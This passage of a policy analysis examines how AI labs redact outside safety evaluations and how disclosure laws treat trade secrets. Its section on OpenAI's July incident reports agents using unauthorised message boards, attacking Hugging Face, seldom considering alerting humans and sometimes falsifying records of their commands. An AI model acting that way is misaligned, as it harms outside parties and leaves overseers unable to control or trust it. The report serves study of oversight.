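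This makes the agreement much less reassuring than it sounds. Capabilities are the one factor that a lab is constantly trying to raise. If a later model were certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the first term would become 1, and the risk would be 1 in 100 for someone who trusted Anthropic on the other two terms and 1 in 4 for the sceptical reader. A newspaper could accurately report that METR agreed the risk was low and still leave out the more important part of the review.

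### Examples the public did not see

Anthropic's report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with evaluations of the monitoring and a section on its limitations. The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

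Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples if they described weaknesses it had not yet repaired. But it could have corrected readers' overall impression, without describing any weakness, by saying that the omitted cases were less favourable than the published ones. The public learned this from METR's review two months after the report appeared.

The case gives some support to the excuse argument, since the redactions happened to make the company look better. But Anthropic also put very unflattering facts in the public version. The Next Web's headline comes from the same report, in which the company disclosed an eleven-month lapse in its use of the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. If the company had used redaction simply to avoid embarrassment, it would have redacted that lapse first.

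Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress criticism in this instance. Even an unused veto can mislead readers, because they see only the reviews that a company allowed and cannot tell how many it blocked. Reviewers who know about the veto may also soften their wording from the start, which a list of redactions would not show.

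The review was also fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR checked the company's reasoning more than its facts. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked an incident, METR would probably have missed it too.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly replied to the October review, but it defended its redactions when METR published a larger assessment the following month.

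### How fast is "not yet by a factor of 2"?

That assessment, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on the redacted material. The assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

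Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He still thought they were right, because the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a strong argument under the cost-benefit test, since an explanation of why a lab's research has sped up may contain several algorithmic secrets, and a competitor who used it would bring forward the risks that METR was worried about.

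The argument is weaker for the speed itself, as distinct from its causes. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares what different readers learned about it:

| Version | Estimate of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, though exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
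| METR's calculation from the private figures | 1.97 on one leading indicator |

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to cover 1.4 as easily as 1.97, and would not guess that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

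The figure of 1.97 reveals no technique, and Anthropic let METR publish it in November. The company would have to explain what harm a franker sentence would have done in August. It might answer that news of rapid progress encourages rivals to speed up, which was one of the objections to Kokotajlo's proposals. But Anthropic had already announced that AI was significantly speeding up its research, and rivals would have learned little more from hearing that the factor was close to two.

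### What readers take on trust

In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposed that evaluators doing this kind of work publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own view. It argues that those scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but as far as possible they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

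METR's reviews for Anthropic meet this standard only in part. Readers of the October review know that the withheld examples counted against the monitoring, but not how many there were or how serious they were, so they can't tell how far to lower their own estimate. The November redactions require even more trust. METR states that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. Honest experts could reach different conclusions from such evidence, and the public has heard from only one evaluator.

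METR has shown some independence. In May, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. But a less demanding evaluator could also publish a confident verdict and point to confidential evidence. Cotra argues that published evidence lets outsiders distinguish a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer. Published details would also help other labs. Researchers at AI companies read one another's reports to learn how to monitor their models, but the reports seldom include enough detail for them to copy the method. Labs could in theory share the detail privately, but Cotra says that people have tried this and found it very difficult.

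Someone also has to judge whether the redactions are justified. METR is well placed to do so, because it has read both versions and can recognise a training method. In its May review, it did not say whether Anthropic had been right to leave evidence out of the public report. METR could sort each important redaction by the reason for it, such as protecting a method, a security weakness or a customer's privacy, and identify those for which it could find no good reason. This would give readers some protection against excessive secrecy without revealing the redacted information.

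In October, Anthropic announced terms for METR's later work inside the company that allow METR to question a redaction in public. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the architecture of Anthropic's models remains off limits even under those terms. To learn how much the models can reason between words, METR would still have to ask the company or test for it.

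## Outside investigators and the right to publish

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test, and roughly 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. METR's reviews of risk reports had mostly dealt with what might go wrong, but this investigation concerned an incident that had harmed another company, so OpenAI had more to lose from a frank account. The results appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

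### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the other question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, so the end date makes sense for an inquiry into that attack. But OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the investigators could not examine either activity. They also had to leave aside whether the incident was part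 of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, which made six days in all. A transcript is the record of what one agent did and thought, and the investigators saw most of the relevant ones only on the last visit:

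| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Much more, but from a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Most of what happened on the main message board |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and outsiders cannot know what a company's selection leaves out if that is all they see. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but said they would accept the existing set if their report could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, which was quicker. The investigators then measured the gap by tracing randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30%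 of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own commands, which happened in about 7% of the transcripts. A report written after the two planned days would have missed this. The investigators' freedom to describe missing data probably helped them get it, because if they hadn't received it, the public would have read that they had seen less than a third of the activity. OpenAI may also simply have needed until mid-August to collect the transcripts, since its own inquiry was still going on.

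About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model that the company calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The investigators could read what the internal model had written but could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the test with one condition changed, which is the normal scientific way to look for a cause.

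METR's investigators could use Sol, and relied on it heavily because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free use for this work, but METR accepted no payment. Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

### What the redaction statement covers

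OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact anything not already public. The investigators state on the first page of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

Under this statement, OpenAI may have removed important passages that the text mentions, as well as passages that the investigators considered unimportant. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and the statement means that they succeeded for every important redaction that remained. A report with this statement is still much more useful than a report without one, because it commits the investigators to a claim about what readers cannot see.

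The investigators' report notes several exceptions. In the most serious one, OpenAI removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The training method may be a legitimate secret, but it may also be the main thing an outsider would want to know about a model that persisted in an attack for days. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents obeyed requests from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because the causes of the behaviour were out of scope. Some critics suspected that OpenAI kept the model away from outsiders partly to protect research secrets, which the report neither confirms nor refutes.

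OpenAI also removed quantities, such as the exact scale of the experiments and the agents' task budgets. One agent had put such a figure into the name it gave itself, so the report replaces part of the name with "[big]". A competitor could use these figures to work out how OpenAI runs its agents. The public probably loses little from the redactions, because readers don't need the figures to judge whether the agents behaved badly.

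The limit on quotations is harder to justify. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. A hundred short excerpts are far too few to train a rival model by distillation. Individual excerpts might still reveal something about OpenAI's training, but a cap on their number does not separate revealing excerpts from harmless ones. Paraphrasing also deprives readers of some evidence, because the investigators admit they were unsure what parts of the passages they paraphrased meant.

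OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for correcting one of their estimates. The investigators had calculated that technical interruptions erased about 7.5% of the agents' activity from their data, but they thought this figure was too high and put the loss at 3–4%. The difference matters little, but readers have to take the lower figure on trust, and a similar redaction could hide the basis for a more important number.

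### Edits and the next invitation

OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. It commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Careful investigators let the subject of a report correct factual mistakes, but changes to emphasis or tone are more delicate because they can give readers a milder impression without altering any claim.

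In a footnote, the investigators admit they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Critics said this proved that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and held the right to redact, and it could decline to invite METR next time. Some thought three people were far too few for an incident of this size. One asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board routinely has when it investigates plane crashes. Speaking generally, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know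 "that it comes at a cost".

The investigators defended the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers in some depth. No law required this. Without them, the public would have had only the company's own report, which OpenAI published on the same day and the investigators had not seen in advance.

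The findings also suggest that OpenAI did not use its influence to keep the worst facts out of the report. The report shows that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and usually carried on. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Readers can therefore put a good deal of trust in the report's factual claims about those few days, although its tone was negotiated.

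The limited scope probably kept more information from the public than the redactions did. Redacting a budget figure withholds a detail, but the investigators could not examine whether there was a wider pattern, so they could not reach a conclusion about one, and no redaction statement records that omission. They partly made up for this by listing what they had not been able to study.

### The promises of September

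After the attack, the leaders of several labs called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff. An embedded evaluator can track a model through training, ask follow-up questions and notice problems that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire, but will also see many more of the lab's secrets.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised them "employee-like access". Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, welcomed these commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings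 had little influence on the labs' decisions.

Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and more than 200 researchers had by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The signatories ask every frontier lab to embed evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Under their terms, no lab should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the evaluator's findings. Labs should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them tell the public where they disagree with one another or the company's staff. The signatories also call for broad access, openness about the terms of each evaluation, and protection from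 retaliation.

The condition about retaliation addresses the fear that METR's footnote describes. An evaluator guaranteed a place in the next inquiry has less reason to soften its findings in this one. Admitting several organisations also helps, because a lab that drops one critic still has to deal with the others.

In late September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Reuters reports that it did not settle how the reviews should be conducted. That leaves open who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and who decides what they publish. A lab could say it has kept its word whether it gives a friendly firm a short tour or opens its code to its fiercest critics.

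### What the labs asked for in private

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, weeks after both had publicly promised the opposite. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

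The labs said they feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Neither measure requires a lab to control an evaluator's report. A third person, who knew of the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said the labs might want that control as well because what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

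Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how Anthropic's models work and the two sides built a relationship.

Treating newcomers differently makes some sense, since an inexperienced firm may reveal a method without realising it. But Anthropic could prevent that by redacting the method. A right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block conclusions it dislikes, and a new firm that hopes to be trusted later has good reason not to test that right. Anthropic had already named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided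 in October. Under the evaluators' letter, any significant business between Anthropic and Accenture would also raise a question about Faculty's independence.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The Hugging Face report fits that description, but another project from the same summer does not. In that project, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions, though they expected more transparency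 in future. The summary came out on 22 October, nine days after OpenAI's statement to Reuters. The practice OpenAI called standard was therefore not universal, though this does not prove that its statement was false, because it had presumably fixed the project's terms before the work began in July.

A right to redact a report can also give a company almost as much control as a right to approve it. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that may redact any non-public information can remove most of the evidence for a conclusion, and sometimes the conclusion too. Whether a redaction right is narrower than a veto depends on the reasons for which the company may redact and on what the evaluator may tell readers about the redactions.

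### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

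The agreement with Apollo Research comes closest to separating methods from conclusions. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and will publish two reports. Under the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

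A ban on redacting bad news depends on enforcement, because OpenAI could still cite intellectual property when it is really worried about its reputation. But Apollo's staff will have read the redacted passage. If the stated reason seems false to them, they can at least tell readers how much the missing evidence mattered, which makes it riskier for the company to give a false reason.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may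 publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating. Its report is therefore unlikely to appear before mid-January. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions of non-public information. It can report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. But Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

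In its new work, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will be able to query versions of the model from different stages of that run, an important improvement on its August investigation, when it could only read what the main model had left behind. METR will also set its own priorities within the agreed limits. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

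Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public cannot rely on it as a check on the company the way it might rely on Apollo's reports.

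Outside researchers complained that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help evaluators find blind spots. Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and is not on the approved list, so employees with something awkward to report are unlikely to do so that way.

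OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a way to get official statements about what they hear informally. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, considers the company's control over staff and access a reason not to call the assessments independent. Transluce, one of the assessors, supports the critics on access, writing that its own terms are not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The accord sets no standard for access, so OpenAI may well have met it without keeping Altman's promise.

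Anthropic's October agreement with METR gave more access, and it too lets METR challenge redactions in public. By the end of November, two leading labs had accepted that at least some evaluators could tell the public when secrecy had affected their work.

### Protecting methods without touching conclusions

A lab can protect a method by controlling what evaluators take out of the building or what they write. Limits on what they take out usually don't affect their conclusions. Control over the text needs closer attention, because a lab with the right to remove a training recipe can use the same right to remove an embarrassing result.

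| Safeguard | Does it protect methods? | Effect on published conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Company devices that stay on site | Yes | Little, if evaluators can return to check their drafts |
| Escorts | Yes | Little, if interviews are private |
| No simultaneous work at a rival | Yes | Little, if the rule applies to individuals |
| Redactions that evaluators can describe | Yes | Readers lose evidence but know that they have lost it |
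| Redactions that evaluators cannot disclose | Yes | Readers may overestimate the evidence |
| Official confirmation of what staff say | Partly | May remove a finding |
| No results on internal models | Yes, but far too broadly | Removes whole findings |
| Approval of the full report | Yes, but far too broadly | May remove any finding |

In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood worked under escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. This makes it hard to copy code or documents, though it cannot stop a person from remembering an idea. It also makes it hard for investigators to check details after they leave. The investigators finished the Hugging Face report away from OpenAI's offices, and in several footnotes they say they could not confirm an anecdote because they no longer had the data. A final day on site with the finished draft would solve most of this problem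 without exposing more secrets.

Escorting outside investigators through the building is harmless, but an escort who sits in on interviews may keep staff from speaking freely. The lab can protect its methods easily enough without an escort in the room, because evaluators already work under confidentiality rules and the lab checks their text before publication.

The proposed ban on working at two labs at once is reasonable for individuals, who cannot forget one company's methods when they work at another, but it would do real damage if applied to whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its comparison of four companies in the spring depended on access to all of them. Few organisations have the skill for this work, so a lab could use an exclusive arrangement to keep a good evaluator away from its competitors, or find that a competitor had already taken the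 one it wanted. OpenAI's protocols also include cool-off periods, which would make it harder for an evaluator to take what he has learned straight to a rival, though long ones would discourage researchers from becoming evaluators.

Among the controls on the text, a redaction that the evaluator can describe does the least harm. It would have covered everything in the Hugging Face report that a competitor could plausibly have used. Sending an unredacted copy to a board committee, as Transluce will, adds a second reader who can judge whether a redacted passage is a trade secret or merely embarrassing. But the committee, which oversees OpenAI, is part of OpenAI's own foundation and has no evident duty to tell the public what it finds.

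The ban on publishing results about internal models is the hardest of the November terms to defend. Researchers can report that an unreleased model deceives its testers without revealing how the model was designed or trained. If the ban had applied in August, the Hugging Face investigators could have published almost nothing about the model behind 95% of the attacking agents. Instead, OpenAI let them describe the model's behavior at length and redacted the details of its training, which shows that a narrower rule can work.

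## Laws that require disclosure and exempt trade secrets

The embedded evaluators work under contracts that a lab can decline to renew, but a law also binds the labs it covers that would never invite an evaluator. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers disclose safety information, and all three let developers keep trade secrets from the public.

### California's SB 53

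The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

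A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

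Google and OpenAI reported on safety late or not at all for some models in 2025. Under SB 53, a large developer that did this now would break the law if the model was above the threshold. The developer could not justify it by citing trade secrets, because the law lets companies remove passages from a document but not withhold the whole document.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives further information in confidence. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Both kinds of report are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised incident totals each year.

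The definition of an incident is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed the risk of catastrophe was materially higher. Some agents did falsify records of their commands, and the developer is the first to judge whether that is enough.

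The rule on redaction has three parts:

1. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.
2. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits.
3. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

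Under the second part, readers learn that text is missing, which METR and Redwood did not have the right to tell them in their review of OpenAI's monitoring. But a company can write only "trade secret" and argue that a fuller description would reveal the secret. The third part preserves evidence for a later lawsuit. The act does not require the company to send the unredacted text to anyone, so an official who doubts a redaction would have to start an investigation to see it.

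Lawmakers had considered stronger checks. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The final act includes neither the audit requirement nor the Attorney General's access to the unredacted protocol.

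The act protects some whistleblowers. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the act, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General. Since the act permits only necessary redactions, such an employee could report a redaction that hides an embarrassing result. This may be the act's best protection against false claims of secrecy, because these employees are likely to know what was redacted. However, they would have to risk their relationship with their employer to report a few deleted lines.

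### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding as of December 2026.

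The amended act is somewhat stricter than SB 53. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must describe its safety practices "in detail". The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also consider requiring companies to report or publish more. That power could matter more than the fines, because the office could ask for a newly important fact, such as a model's serial depth, without a new law.

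New York also removed a check on redactions. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the original version let the state's Attorney General and its homeland security division see the unredacted safety protocol on request. The amended act, like SB 53, only requires the company to keep the unredacted version.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose much more to regulators than to the public. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters and training methods, all of which American labs treat as algorithmic secrets. Officials must keep it confidential. If OpenAI offers Astra in Europe, the AI Office can therefore ask whether the model loops its layers, which OpenAI has declined to say publicly.

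A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet their duties under the act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is needed to assess or reduce risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

| Law | Applies from | What the public gets | What officials get |
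|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| AI Act and code | August 2025 | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries | Technical documentation on request, safety frameworks and model reports |

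The European arrangement lets someone outside the company judge whether a secret matters for safety. It also creates another place from which the secret could leak, and it works only if the AI Office has staff who can understand what they receive. Like readers of METR's redacted reviews, the public still has to trust a judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

### No federal override

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law when a panel in Washington debated the subject on 1 December 2026. SB 53 and California's other disclosure laws therefore remain in force.

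Federal politicians have tried to displace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of such moves, none of which was a statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models.

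In exchange, the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. This would have been a much stronger check on secrecy than California's redaction rule, because independent auditors would have read what the company left out. But the public would have lost California's law on training data, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists among the laws affected.

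The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan announced a change that would let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

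### Training data in California

Disclosure rules are harder for legislators to write for training data than for test results, because the same facts interest the public and competitors. A list of the image collections used to train a model could help an illustrator find out whether a company copied her drawings, but it could also help a rival lab choose its own training data.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. It applies to small companies as well as large ones, and to systems released since 2022. The summary has to cover twelve topics, which Mondaq lists in full. They differ a good deal in how much they would help a competitor:

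| Topics | What a competitor might learn |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Which data to look for |
| Number of data points; their types; how the data serves the system's purpose | The rough size and mix of the data |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | Possibly part of the training recipe |
| When the developer collected the data; when it first used them | Little |
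| Whether the data include copyrighted, personal or aggregate consumer information | Almost nothing |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates | Little, since the practice is common |

AB 2013 exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. Companies have protected their secrets by keeping the summaries it requires very general. Mondaq found that OpenAI and Anthropic both named broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, but no specific datasets. OpenAI disclosed that its data include material "that may be protected by copyright", which was already clear from the lawsuits against AI companies. Anthropic added that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler.

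These statements touch on every topic but would help hardly anyone. The illustrator cannot tell from them whether to look further, and a researcher cannot check whether test questions were in the training set. It is unclear whether they satisfy the law, because the legislature did not define how much detail a high-level summary needs. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's general unfair competition law as the likely means of enforcement.

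### Training data in Europe

The EU has tried to prevent such vagueness with a standard form. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template, although they have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. Among other things, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the domains that supplied the most web content. They don't have to list every page or disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, which would be more useful to a competitor.

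*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) graded five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four passed. Swiss AI's summary for its Apertus model earned top marks throughout, Hugging Face's for SmolLM also passed, and only Microsoft's for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that used the template, and the researchers found none from any other leading developer. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about data in other documents.

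Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded labs could do what small teams have done. This is convincing about the work required, but it doesn't show that the labs would lose as little by disclosing, because an open-source developer has already decided to share its methods and has no secret dataset to protect. Still, the template asks every developer for the same limited information. A lab that thinks one answer would reveal a secret could fill in the rest, so it is hard to explain publishing nothing as a way to protect trade secrets.

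A better explanation is that the Commission could not punish a company for breaking this duty until August 2026, so a lab risked little by waiting in March. The finding shows how leading labs treated a legal duty to disclose before anyone could fine them for breaking it.

### xAI's lawsuit

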